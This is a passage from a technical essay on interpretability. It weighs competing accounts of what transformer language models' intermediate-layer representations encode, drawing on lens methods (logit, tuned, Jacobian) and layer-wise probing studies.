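The function g₁ is trained without any signal from z₂, so training does not push it to produce information that helps g₂. Suppose x is a whole number, z₁ is the x-th Fibonacci number and z₂ is the next one, and g₂ is too small to compute z₂ from x. For x = 10, g₁ could output 55.0000000000034 instead of 55, encoding the previous Fibonacci number, 34, in the decimals. Then g₂ would only have to add 34 to 55. But g₂ receives the true 55 in training, so the extra digits never reach it. They also make the output of g₁ slightly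 wrong, so training removes them.

Both losses train the shared function f. If f is too small to fit both perfectly, training will sometimes reduce its accuracy on z₁ to improve its accuracy on z₂. But even f is not trained to predict a z₁ that would make z₂ easier to predict, because the second loss doesn't depend on the model's own prediction of z₁.

The toy model has no attention layers, but it maps easily onto a transformer. At a given position, g₁ corresponds to the last layer and the unembedding, and f corresponds to the layers below. g₂ corresponds to the computation at later positions. The refinement account could therefore be right about the top of the network and the two-jobs account about the rest.

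The model as a whole learns only to predict next tokens, since every gradient starts from some next-token loss. That could be a reply to janus, but the question here is about the vector at one position, and for "Obama" three of the four losses concern tokens other than the next one.

The gradient argument is sound, but it establishes only an incentive. If breadcrumbs already give later positions most of what they need, or if the model has capacity to spare, the incentive may have little effect. Elhage and colleagues found that token embeddings leave much of a long vector free, which suggests that space in the vector need not be scarce, though layers and parameters might be.

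### A middle stage of its own

The refinement and two-jobs accounts both explain a vector by the predictions it helps make. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Anthropic researchers, focuses more on what the middle layers hold. It argues that these layers hold a few unspoken words at a time. These words stand for concepts the model is using in its reasoning, and they neither repeat the input nor predict the next token.

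To complete the prompt "The capital of the state where Barack Obama was born is" with "Honolulu", a model would plausibly first work out "Hawaii", which is neither in the prompt nor the right next token.

The researchers expect such a stage because a common format is useful. If one layer computes "Hawaii" and writes it in a form that many later layers can read, they can use it to find the capital, the climate or the largest island. Without a common format, each part of the network that produces results would need a separate format for each part that uses them. Ten producers and ten users would need a hundred formats, whereas with a common format each of the twenty would have to learn only one.

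The researchers take the comparison from global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that many specialised processes run in parallel and a few results at a time become available to all of them. The similarity is mostly functional, since a transformer has no recurrent loops within a single pass and no obviously separate input processors. They take no position on whether models have experiences.

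The common format consists of words, which may seem odd. In a summary for general readers, Anthropic explains that the representations are positioned to influence what Claude might say, which may differ from what it is saying now. "Hawaii" could be such a representation even if the model never writes the word, because the model could name the state if asked. This links the middle-stage account to later outputs, but more loosely than a prediction of any particular later word would.

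*Verbalizable Representations* divides the network into sensory, workspace and motor layers. In the sensory layers, roughly the first third, the researchers find almost nothing readable with their Jacobian lens, though they say the lens itself may be failing there. The workspace runs from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth. In the motor layers above it, representations of the next token replace the workspace's contents.

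The "workspace" account leaves out most of what the middle layers hold. The readable words explain at most a tenth of the variance in the vectors, and the lens can only find concepts that have single-token names. The rest could include provisional guesses and information for later positions. The evidence also comes mainly from Claude models that had further training after pretraining. The researchers compared such a model with its base version and found that this training added new contents, such as reactions to a user's message while the model was still processing it. Next-token loss therefore cannot explain everything they describe.

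### Where the accounts conflict

All sides in this debate accept that the final vector encodes a prediction of the next token and that later positions use the vectors from earlier ones. The refinement account conflicts with its two rivals if it means that each vector consists mainly of a provisional guess about the next token. The weaker claim, that every vector contains some such guess among other things, is compatible with both.

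The refinement and middle-stage accounts explain the Honolulu prompt differently. Suppose "Hawaii" scores highly in a middle layer. On the refinement account, it is an early guess at the next word, which later layers correct to "Honolulu". On the middle-stage account, later layers use "Hawaii" to look up the answer, and it was never a candidate for the next word. One could test this by replacing "Hawaii" with "Texas" in the vector. The answer should change to "Austin" if later layers use the state to find the capital, but there is no reason to expect that if they are only correcting a bad guess.

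The method used to read a representation can bias the answer. Barez and colleagues point out that the tuned lens mainly shows what the model is likely to predict, not what it is computing, and that its learned maps may hide intermediate steps. *Verbalizable Representations* similarly says that the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the output. The Jacobian lens is biased too, because it describes every vector by the words that vector makes the model more likely to say, so whatever it finds will look like something the model could say.

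The two-jobs and middle-stage accounts don't depend on each other. In the Honolulu example, the model could work out "Hawaii" at the last position and use it only there, without helping any later position. Conversely, an induction head's record of the previous token helps later positions without being a concept in a shared workspace.

Evidence that a model prepares later words doesn't by itself show that later losses shaped the vector. A model that already represents "orange" when it writes "an" is preparing one word beyond its target, but training on the loss for "an" is enough to produce this behavior. The refinement account can therefore allow for some planning.

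Four questions separate the accounts. The table gives the refinement account in its strong form, since the weak form rules out very little.

| Question | Refinement of a guess | Two jobs | A middle stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| At what depth does the vector turn to the next token? | Almost at once, with gradual improvement after that | Gradually, and mostly in upper layers, where later positions have few chances left to read it | In the last few layers |
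| What do middle layers hold? | A rough version of the final prediction | A partial prediction together with information for later positions | Concepts in current use that are neither the input nor the next token, among much else |
| Do later losses shape earlier vectors? | Hardly, because later positions make do with breadcrumbs | Yes, by pre-caching, especially when capacity is short | Probably, but the account does not require it |
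| Does the model prepare and use particular later words? | Only where the later word helps to predict the next one | Possibly, though general information about the text may be enough | It can, and such words should be readable in middle layers before the model writes them |

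## Where a representation turns from the current token to the next

At some depth, the vector at "Obama" has to change from resembling "Obama" to resembling "was". The refinement account places this change almost at the start, the two-jobs account places it mostly in the upper layers, and the middle-stage account places it in the last few layers. Some researchers have looked for the change by estimating how much information the vector contains about each token, and others by applying the model's unembedding to the vector and checking which token scores highest.

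### One architecture, three training tasks

The closest thing to a controlled test of the training target is still a 2019 study by Voita and colleagues. They trained three copies of a six-layer transformer: one to predict the next token, one to fill in hidden tokens as BERT does, and one as the encoder of a translation model. All three had the same initial weights and read the same English sentences, taken from 5.8 million English-German pairs. The results held for other initial weights and for English-French data with up to 38 million pairs.

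To find out how much a vector reveals about a token, they estimated the mutual information between the two. This is hard to do directly with vectors of 512 numbers, because hardly any vector occurs twice. They therefore took 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens, sorted each layer's vectors into 10,000 clusters of similar ones, and kept only the number of the cluster. With C for the cluster and X for the token, the mutual information is:

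I(C; X) = Σ p(c, x) · log [ p(c, x) / ( p(c) · p(x) ) ], summed over all clusters c and tokens x

Suppose the only tokens were "is", "are", "was" and "were", all equally common. If every cluster contained a single word, knowing the cluster would give 2 bits of information, enough to identify the word. If half the clusters mixed "is" and "was" equally and the other half mixed "are" and "were" equally, it would give 1 bit. If every cluster contained all four words in equal shares, it would give none.

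In the next-token model, information about the current token fell from layer to layer while information about the next token rose. The translation encoder also lost information about the current token, but much less. The masked model lost some in its lower layers and then regained it in the top two.

The masked model's recovery makes sense because its target is the token that belongs at that same position. Training replaces some input tokens with random ones, and the model has to restore the originals. At those positions, information about the random token fell with depth and information about the original rose. So both models that predict tokens replace information about their input with information about their target, while the translation encoder, which predicts nothing at its own positions, mostly keeps information about its input.

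The comparison between the next-token model and the other two is confounded because only the next-token model has a causal mask. The masked model and the translation encoder both read the whole sentence, so comparing them avoids this problem. They differ most in the top layers, where the masked model has to output a token and the translation encoder does not. This is good evidence that the training target shapes the upper layers, but weaker evidence about next-token prediction in particular.

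Voita and colleagues also tracked grammar, using labels that describe what a word combines with on its left and on its right. In the next-token model, information about the left part of the label rose and then fell across the layers, while information about the right part increased. The middle layers of this small network therefore held an analysis of the preceding text that was partly lost by the top layer.

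They acknowledged that mutual information is hard to estimate from finite samples in many dimensions, so they checked their estimate another way. For each of 100 words, they mixed 1,000 occurrences with 9,000 occurrences of similar words and counted how many of a vector's nearest neighbours were the same word. The resulting curves looked much like those for mutual information.

Both methods, however, detect only differences large enough to move a vector to another cluster or change its neighbours. If information about the current token remained in a few of the 512 dimensions while the rest changed, both would show it as lost. The clustering also covered only very common tokens, and information about a rare word may be worth keeping through more layers.

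### Is the current token lost or only harder to read?

A trained probe can detect a signal that is too weak to affect clusters. In *Rethinking the Understanding Ability across LLMs through Mutual Information*, Wang, Ding and Zou (2025) trained linear decoders to recover the input tokens from the vectors of existing models. In RoBERTa-large, a masked model, recovery declined gently from the first layer to the last. In OPT-2.7B, a next-token model, it rose sharply, peaked in the middle layers and then fell towards the output.

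Neither curve quite repeats the 2019 result. The masked model's curve did not recover in the top layers, and the curve for OPT, the next-token model, rose at first. But the two models differ in size and training data as well as in their objective, so this comparison is much less controlled. The rise in OPT probably means that the tokens became easier for a linear decoder to identify, not that the vectors gained information, because no vector identifies a token better than the token's own embedding.

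The scores fell modestly in the top layers. The decoder still scored 0.88 out of 1 for recovering the words of short question-answering texts from the vectors just before OPT's last layer, and 0.82 for news, compared with 0.89 and 0.88 for RoBERTa-large. Most of the current token's identity was therefore still present just before the last layer.

In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) trained a linear map for each layer from the vector at a position to the input embedding of the token there. They tested Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, along with two models adapted to produce text embeddings. The current token was easy to read in the earliest layers and hardest to read around the middle. It then became partly readable again before fading near the output.

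This result corrects the steady decline reported in 2019, but the causal mask limits the possible explanations for the recovery. In BERT, other positions can read a token in early layers and pass information about it back in later ones. In a causal model, position i can read only itself and earlier positions, and the earlier positions do not depend on x(i). So for any given preceding text, any information about x(i) in the vector at layer 20 must already have been in the vector at layer 15.

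Later layers can gather more evidence about x(i) from the context, which might explain a little of the recovery. The rest of the recovered information must have been in the middle layers already, in a form the probe decoded less accurately. A dip in a probe's accuracy therefore overstates how much information about the current token the model has discarded.

Studies also disagree about the target. *The Generalization Ridge* (2025) reports that information about the target peaks in early-to-intermediate layers and then declines, whereas Voita and colleagues found a steady rise. The two results may be compatible, because the newer estimate compares the vectors with a whole target sequence instead of a single next token. If a vector narrows down to one word in the layers near the output, it would gain information about that word and lose information about the rest of the sequence.

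### The logit lens

The other approach asks what the model would predict if it stopped at a middle layer. The logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, takes the vector at position i after layer k and applies the model's final steps to it:

scores(i, k) = Unembed( norm( h(i, k) ) )

Here norm is the normalisation the model applies after its last layer. At k = L the formula gives the model's output, and at any lower k it gives a readout that the model never computes. The method needs no training, but it can find only what is written in the format of the output.

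*interpreting GPT* applied the lens to GPT-2 on the abstract of the paper that introduced GPT-3. The early readouts were sometimes nonsense and sometimes plausible but shallow, and later ones came steadily closer to the final prediction. After "an aut", the readout first completed the word as "autoreceptor" and later as "autoregressive". After "175", the readout was first "million" and then a comma, although the text continued with "billion". By the middle layers, the model's final top prediction was usually among the leading candidates.

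The readouts almost never looked like the input. After a single layer, the distribution was already closer to the final output, 47 layers away, than to the token the model had just read. This puzzled nostalgebraist, who had expected the change to be gradual.

An addendum to the post partly resolved the puzzle. The first comparison used a measure of difference that changes when the two distributions are swapped, and swapping them made the jump away from the input much smaller. The current token also often ranked in the hundreds or low thousands out of 50,257 tokens, where an unrelated token would rank about 25,000 on average, so the input had not disappeared even though it no longer ranked first.

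How well a token kept its rank depended on context. The ranks of three commas in the same passage changed quite differently across the layers. The word "plasma", which the model later had to copy, kept an unusually good rank at its first appearance. Rare words may keep their rank because they are worth copying, but nostalgebraist noted that the pieces of "GPT" were also rare and did not keep theirs nearly as well.

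Part of the explanation may be that the first layer does a special job. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) found in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* that deleting the first layer ruined the predictions of every model tested, while deleting a middle layer did little harm. They suggest that the first layer works as an extension of the embedding. If so, it could rewrite "Obama" into a form that the higher layers use but the output table does not map back to "Obama". The readout would then change even though the model had made no progress towards predicting "was".

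Words that consist of several tokens are another problem for the lens. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, found that Llama2-7B assembles such words mostly in layer 1. Attention carries a signal from the earlier tokens to the last one, and the feed-forward part combines that signal with the last token's embedding. The vector at "oregressive" may then represent the whole word "autoregressive", which has no entry in the vocabulary.

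### The crossover in Gemma-2-2B

Lys and colleagues used the logit lens to measure this turn from the current token to the next. Their main model was Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google with 26 layers. They ran it on 1,000 sequences from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and decoded the vector at every position after every layer. They counted how often the top five decoded tokens included the current token and how often they included the next token in the text.

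Up to about layer 6, the readouts mostly matched the current token. From about layer 21, they mostly matched the next token or something close to it in meaning. In between, many readouts matched neither and looked like fragments of computer code. Matches with the next token became more common than matches with the current token near layer 17, about two thirds of the way up.

Their example comes from an article on the Fourier transform, in a passage that reads "musical chord into the intensities of its". These are the top readouts at two neighbouring positions:

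| Layers | At "musical" (next token: "chord") | At "chord" (next token: "into") |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | musical | chord |
| 10 | musical | chords |
| 11–17 | musical | itself |
| 18–20 | musical | into |
| 21–26 | instrument | into |

At "musical", the readout stays on the input for 20 layers and then switches directly to the final prediction, "instrument", which is sensible but wrong. At "chord", the readout leaves the input ten layers earlier. It then becomes "itself" for seven layers, although that word is neither the input nor a likely continuation. "Itself" also appears in the middle layers at two of the five other positions in the example, so it may be more a quirk of these layers than a prediction about the text.

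The "musical" column also shows a bias in the counts. They use the token that actually came next rather than the model's final prediction, so a wrong prediction never counts as a match. The input match can start near 100%, but the target match can never exceed the model's top-five accuracy, which pushes the crossover upwards. A count based on the model's final prediction would probably place it somewhat lower.

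Because a top-five count can hide gradual change, Lys and colleagues also measured how far each vector lies along the line from the input token's embedding to the target token's. A value of 0 means the input and 1 means the target. If a and b are the two embeddings, the natural formula is:

position on the line = ( h − a ) · ( b − a ) / ‖ b − a ‖²

By this measure, the transition in Gemma-2-2B was also near layer 17, and Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B showed similar transitions at other depths. But a value of 0.5 is ambiguous, because the formula gives exactly 0.5 if a and b have the same length and h is at right angles to both. A vector unrelated to either token would therefore appear halfway between them.

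### What a late crossover means for the layers below it

A late crossover is evidence against the strong refinement account. If Gemma-2-2B stopped at layer 12 and used its normal output step, it would mostly produce the current token or gibberish, so its vectors at that depth are not rough predictions of the next token in the output format. They might still contain such a prediction in another format, which a lens with a learned translation step could find.

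Support for the next token can build up in layers before the crossover, so the crossover does not show when the model did the work of predicting it. Suppose the embeddings of "musical" and "instrument" are two vectors a and b of length 1, at right angles to each other. If the vector at some layer is 5a + 4b, the readout is "musical". If the next layer adds 2b, the vector becomes 5a + 6b and the readout flips to "instrument". Two thirds of the "instrument" component was there before the flip, and the "musical" component is unchanged after it.

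The crossover also doesn't show what the lower layers are for. Layer 10 might compute the topic of the sentence, which helps predict the next word without identifying a particular word. It could equally compute something that only a later position needs. In both cases, the readout would still give the input token or become nonsense.

Lys and colleagues see the persistence of the input as a flaw. To test this, they trained small models in the style of GPT-2, with 150 million parameters and 12 layers, on 10 billion tokens. They weakened the residual stream by a factor α before adding a layer's output:

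h(i, k+1) = α · h(i, k) + F( norm( h(i, k) ) )

Setting α to zero made training worse, so they reduced the stream without removing it. They tried this at one layer at a time, and also let another model learn where to do it. The table gives the unchanged model's accuracy on four text collections and the points that each version gained over it:

| Text | Unchanged model | Gain, weakened at a fixed layer | Gain, learned |
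|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext | 28.46 | +0.16 | +0.29 |
| LAMBADA | 32.99 | +0.39 | +0.53 |
| OpenWebText | 34.74 | +0.10 | +0.76 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 38.87 | +0.11 | +0.32 |

The learned version gained between 0.3 and 0.8 points. These differences are small given only one score per setting, though they all go in the same direction. The location of the best cut is more informative. Among the fixed cuts, weakening the stream at the first layer helped most, followed by the last layer. If the leftover input seriously hindered the turn, the best cut would probably be near the turn itself. A trained model can also cancel the input when it interferes, so the input may not be much of a hindrance.

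### Stages of depth

Other researchers have tried to work out what the layers below the crossover do. Lad and colleagues deleted single layers, or swapped neighbouring ones, in models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi families with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Apart from the first and last layers, this did surprisingly little damage, and the models kept 72–95% of their accuracy. From these and other measurements they proposed four stages:

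1. In the first layers, the model combines neighbouring tokens into words and names. Attention is most local here.
2. Up to about the middle, it builds features of the text. Probes for properties such as place and time improve quickly, but the logit lens shows very little progress towards a prediction.
3. From about the middle, it turns these features into candidates for the next token.
4. In the last layers, it sharpens or corrects the resulting distribution.

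Part of the evidence for the third stage comes from the weights. Lad and colleagues multiplied each feed-forward neuron's output weights by the unembedding to see which tokens the neuron promotes. Neurons that strongly promote a small set of tokens begin to appear around the model's midpoint and are most common about 85% of the way through its layers. In the last few layers, they are outnumbered by neurons that suppress particular tokens. This method is separate from the logit lens but depends on the same output format, so it would miss a neuron in a lower layer that promoted a prediction in some other format.

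They describe the second stage as building features for "either the next token or for future tokens", so the stages are compatible with both the two-jobs account and the middle-stage account. They also warn that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy and that several stages can run at once.

Csordás and colleagues found a sharper break in the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. Around the middle of the network, the layers' outputs become much smaller relative to the residual stream. In most of the first half, layers tend to add vectors that point against the residual stream and partly erase its contents, while in the second half they tend to reinforce them. The measure does not show what the first half erases, though the current token is an obvious candidate.

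The logit lens readout begins to approach the final prediction at this same depth, and skipping a layer above it no longer has much effect on later positions. The two-jobs account predicts this, since a vector can turn into a prediction once later positions no longer need information from it. The match in depth suggests, but doesn't show, that one change allows the other.

Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps between the layers of two Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, and found the best matches between layers at the same relative depth. The larger model seems to stretch the same sequence of steps over more layers. They found no sign that it waits longer before turning a vector into a prediction, as it could if that took a fixed number of layers.

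Csordás and colleagues also tested more directly whether next-token prediction determines how a model uses its depth. They trained transformers with 244 million parameters on maths problems, some with a loss on every token and some with a loss only on the answer. The models with a loss only on the answer used more of their layers to work it out. The researchers suggest that predicting the largely unpredictable words of a question takes up capacity. They examined only four problems this way, but this is one of the few results here that comes from changing the loss rather than only observing a finished model.

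Upper layers can also approach the output gradually in models trained without next-token prediction. *From Words to Amino Acids* applied a learned lens to ESM2, a protein model trained to predict the hidden amino acid at the same position. The lens's readouts moved slowly towards the final output, and in the larger versions of ESM2 they improved most in the last layers. Apparently, any model that has to predict a token at the top uses its upper layers to settle on one. Next-token training differs in that the predicted token is the one after the input token.

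The training objective can still change how a model uses its lower layers. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5, a next-token model, with LLaDA, a diffusion language model trained to restore corrupted sequences. In LLaDA, the vectors barely changed direction over the first 13 layers (the cosine similarity between neighbouring layers was above 0.95). Qwen2.5 had no such plateau. LLaDA kept 94% of its score on school maths problems after skipping six of its 32 layers, while Qwen2.5 kept only 42% after skipping four.

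Dream-7B, a third model, started as Qwen2.5 and was then trained as a diffusion model. Its layers still behaved like those of Qwen2.5, so the way next-token training organises layers can persist through later diffusion training. The comparison between LLaDA and Qwen2.5 is not controlled, since the models differ in more than their training objective. Goel and colleagues also measured only how much the vectors change, not which token they resemble.

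The reason the middle layers are unreadable may have little to do with the next token. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) studied models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters and found that the vector at the first position becomes extremely long in the middle layers. They prove that this compresses the set of vectors as a whole, so that a few directions account for most of the variation. They propose that a model first mixes information across positions, then compresses it and finally refines it into a prediction.

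Researchers disagree about how this compression affects a representation's content. *Layer by Layer* (2025) argues that it helps a model keep relevant information and discard noise, and that intermediate layers therefore often give the best text embeddings. Rizwan and colleagues found that both the current token and the meaning of the sentence were harder to read at 40–60% of the depth than in later layers. One of their models, which had no causal mask, showed a similar dip even though its compression changed little with depth, so compression is probably not the whole cause.

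### Different tokens turn at different depths

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) measured how the turning point depends on the word the model is about to predict, using the tuned lens. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which both have 32 layers, words such as "the" first became the lens's top prediction around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. These layer numbers are not comparable with the crossover in Gemma, because predictions appear at lower layers with the tuned lens than with the logit lens.

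Some of this difference may be luck. In the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top readouts were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. By the last layer, about 80% of these early readouts had changed. If the readout from the lower layers is nearly always a word like "the", it will be right early whenever the answer is "the", even though those layers have not computed the answer. Gupta and colleagues do not think the lens causes this bias toward common words, because when they retrained it with a thousand times less weight on the most common token, that token still dominated the early readouts.

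Multi-token answers are a better test, because their parts are seldom such common words. For three-token facts such as "New York City", the first token became the top prediction around layer 27 of Pythia-6.9B, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. "City" is easy to predict once "New York" is in the text. So for the same kind of word, the representation can turn to the next token early or late, depending on how much the preceding text already determines that token.

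The location of the evidence in the prompt also affects how many layers a prediction takes to settle. Kongmanee (2025), in *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*, gave a model questions together with a series of documents, one of which contained the answer. The study used the logit lens to record the layer at which the right answer first ranked top and the layer from which it stayed there. When the relevant document was in the middle of the series, the answer first ranked top at a similar depth but took many more layers to settle.

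Gupta and colleagues also found a turn without using a lens. They ran Pythia-6.9B on a sentiment question, to be answered with "positive" or "negative", and copied the vector at the last position into a run on a multiple-choice question. When they copied it in the lower layers, the model still answered with one of the letters A to D. Above a certain layer, it answered "positive" or "negative" instead. That layer was close to the one at which the tuned lens first ranked all the permitted answers at the top. By that layer, the vector evidently determined which kind of answer the model would give, but later layers still had to choose between the options.

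This variation makes average curves hard to interpret. If every vector in a model turned abruptly, but at different layers spread evenly between 5 and 25, the average would rise smoothly and look like gradual refinement. A single position can look very different from the average, as in the "musical" column in Gemma-2-2B, where the top readout changes once in 26 layers.

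## Whether middle layers hold a next-token guess or something else

In the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B, the logit lens often produced fragments that looked like computer code instead of the current or next token. Those layers may contain no guess at the next token, or they may contain one in a form that the model's output step can't decode. Researchers have since built two better lenses, which produce different results for the same vectors.

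### Why the logit lens fails on some models

The logit lens works only if a direction represents the same concept in every layer, but training requires only the last layers to match the unembedding. As *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out, a layer can store a concept along any direction that later layers can use.

Suppose a representation has just two numbers, and the unembedding uses the first as the score for "Hawaii" and the second as the score for "Honolulu". If a middle layer stores "Hawaii" in the second number, later layers treat the vector (1, 4) as "Hawaii". The logit lens would still return "Honolulu", because it applies the unembedding, which gives "Honolulu" the higher score.

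In 2023, Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens worked badly on several models. On a sample text, its readouts from GPT-Neo-2.7B made no sense before layer 21 of 32. In BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the top readout was often the input token in more than half the layers.

They suggest two causes besides a change of direction. The first is that the logit lens leaves out everything the later layers add, which is harmless only if those additions average out to zero. If the later layers add roughly the same vector to every representation, the unembedding depends on that vector, and every earlier readout will be off by the same amount. The second is that a few coordinates vary far more than the rest, and how much they stand out differs between layers. In Pythia 12B, layer 4 introduces two such coordinates. Even without these coordinates, the pattern of variation changes steadily with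 depth.

Belrose and colleagues measured the logit lens's error by comparing its average prediction over a body of text with the average of the model's final predictions. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia 160M differ from those of Pythia 12B, a model 75 times as large, by 0.0068 bits. When the lens's error is as large as in GPT-Neo-2.7B, a nonsensical readout is not evidence that the layer lacks a prediction.

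### A lens trained to match the output

The tuned lens corrects for all this with a learned matrix A_k and a learned constant vector b_k for each layer k:

scores(i, k) = Unembed( norm( A_k · h(i, k) + b_k ) )

If A_k leaves the vector unchanged and b_k is zero, this is the logit lens, and training starts from there. The model's own weights stay fixed. Write p(v) for the probability the model finally gives to token v, and q(v) for the probability the lens gives it. Training adjusts A_k and b_k to minimise the average over many positions of:

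Σ p(v) · log [ p(v) / q(v) ], summed over all tokens v

The lens is trained to match the model's own output, not the actual next token, so training doesn't reward it for learning anything about the text that the model hasn't learned. Belrose and colleagues trained each lens for only 250 steps, on about 65 million tokens in all.

On models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted the next token much better than the logit lens, and its predictions improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer. It also worked on BLOOM and GPT-Neo. A map trained for one layer usually worked on nearby layers with a modest loss of accuracy, which suggests the coordinates change gradually.

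A serious objection to treating this as support for the refinement account is that a map trained to match the final output will produce a prediction wherever one can be inferred, whether or not the model has made one yet. For example, if a middle layer represents a question about a colour, the map can learn that such vectors are usually followed by a colour word as the output and return the most likely one, even though the model might not work out the answer until ten layers later.

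*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the July 2026 paper by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, gives evidence that this happens. One of its prompts asks for a colour, and the model has to work out "Mars" on the way to "red". Here are the top readouts from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with three lenses, including the Jacobian lens that the paper introduces:

| Part of the network | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
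|---|---|---|---|
| From about 38% of depth | fragments such as "vah" | red | color |
| From about 58% | Mars, then red | red | Mars, then red |
| Last few layers | red | red | red |

The tuned lens already gives "red" at a depth where the Jacobian lens still gives only "color", and "Mars" hardly appears in the tuned lens's output.

The tuned lens's results in the lowest layers are even less informative. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, Gurnee and colleagues found that the learned matrix did almost nothing. The tuned lens's whole advantage over the logit lens came from the constant b_k, which is the same for every input and so can't reflect anything the model has computed about the text. A constant like this could also explain why "the" dominated the tuned lens's early readouts in Pythia-6.9B, although Gupta and colleagues argued that the lens did not cause this.

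Belrose and colleagues tested whether their lens depends on features the model itself uses. They searched for the directions that most influence the lens's output and removed them from the model's representations. Removing these directions tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output as well. So the tuned lens does rely on features the model uses, and it shows that middle layers hold information from which one can often infer the next token, though not that the model has already computed a prediction at those layers.

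### The Jacobian lens, step by step

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, starts from the effect of a vector instead of what one can infer from it. Suppose we change the representation at position i after layer k by a tiny amount. The change passes through the remaining layers and, by way of attention, reaches later positions too. For any position j from i onwards, the matrix of derivatives

∂h(j, L) / ∂h(i, k)

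gives the resulting change in the final vector at position j. This matrix is called a Jacobian. It has one row for every number in the final vector and one column for every number in the vector we changed. In the six-word sentence about Obama, the vector at position 2 has five of them, for positions 2 to 6.

One Jacobian describes one use of the vector in one text. To find out what a direction does in general, Gurnee and colleagues average over all source positions i, all target positions j ≥ i and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each:

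J_k = average of ∂h(j, L) / ∂h(i, k)

This leaves a single matrix for each layer. The lens multiplies a representation by that matrix, then applies the model's usual output steps:

lens(i, k) = softmax( Unembed( norm( J_k · h(i, k) ) ) )

In the two-number example, increasing the second number in the middle layer would on average increase the first number at the end. J_k would therefore swap the two numbers, turning (1, 4) into (4, 1), and "Hawaii" would get the highest score.

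If J_k is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the formula becomes the logit lens. The two lenses must agree in the last layer. A change to h(i, L) changes that vector by the same amount and affects no other position, so the average is a multiple of the identity, and the normalisation removes the multiple. Gurnee and colleagues found that the lenses agree closely over the last several layers and diverge in earlier layers.

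The averaging also makes the J-lens much less specific to the next token. A text of 128 tokens has 8,256 pairs of positions with j ≥ i, and only 128 of these link a vector to the prediction at its own position. Those 128 have a disproportionate effect on the average because their Jacobians tend to be large, especially in upper layers. Still, the result is closer to a list of words that the vector makes the model more likely to say at some point. *Silent Alarm* (2026), which uses the J-lens to compare how models recognise danger, warns against reading it as a next-token prediction.

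The J-lens is the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token, and through most of the network it does worse than even the uncorrected logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues see this as an advantage. On six sets of prompts that each require an unstated intermediate concept, the J-lens was the best at finding that concept and the tuned lens was the worst, though the J-lens's lead over the logit lens was small on two of the sets.

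### The middle band in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In the workspace layers, the middle band from about 38% to 92% of the depth, the same words often top the J-lens readouts across many neighbouring positions. In later layers, the top words change from position to position, and the lens's next-token accuracy, which had been rising slowly, jumps.

In one example, the prompt is "Count to five and introspect deeply," and the model just counts to five. While it counts, the middle-layer readouts include "thoughts" and "consciousness", as well as "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the reply. In the last few layers, the next token of the count replaces these words.

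To estimate how many words a vector holds at once, Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt it as a sum of J-lens directions, one for each word, and kept adding directions until another helped no more than a random direction would. The typical number was about 25, which is probably more than the number of separate ideas, because one idea can bring in many related words. For example, after the model read only "shark", its readouts included "whale", "fish" and "ocean". When it read a list of unrelated words, a single layer held only one or two of them.

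The readouts could still be provisional guesses in some loose sense, and disturbing them is one way to check. Gurnee and colleagues switched off the 1% of attention heads in the middle band that were best at copying J-lens directions from one position to another. In the most affected layers, only 67% of the readout's top 25 words at each position stayed in the top 25, compared with 86% when equally many random heads in the same layers were switched off. The model's top choice for the next token changed at just 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads.

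If the top words were drafts of the next token, replacing a third of them should have changed the model's predictions more. This comparison is imperfect because many next tokens are so easy to predict that almost no disturbance would change the top choice. But the lost content clearly mattered for another task, in which the researchers inserted concepts into the vectors at the user's message and asked the model to report what it detected. The model named the concept in 54% of trials normally and in 9% with the copying heads off.

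The clearest evidence against the strong refinement account comes from experiments that swap one concept for another. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers "8", and "spider" appears in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, the answer changed to "6". Across 50 such prompts, the swap produced the answer for the new concept in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

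Swapping the animals worked earlier than swapping the numbers, typically by about 17% of the network's depth, so the model seems to use the animal before it has the number. If the direction for "spider" already contained a bit of "8", both swaps should work at the same depth.

In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, an outside researcher invited by Anthropic finds this persuasive but reports a less clear-cut result for Qwen 3.6 27B, where swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. The reviewer suspects the questions were too easy. If "France" and "Paris" differ by a fixed "capital city" direction, the model can reach the answer by adding "Frenchness" to "capital city", without taking two separate steps.

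Gurnee and colleagues say that the next token sometimes appears in the middle band too, and that they drew the line between the workspace and the output layers after looking at the data. So a middle layer can contain a guess at the next token alongside "spider", as the weak version of the refinement account allows.

### English on the way to other languages

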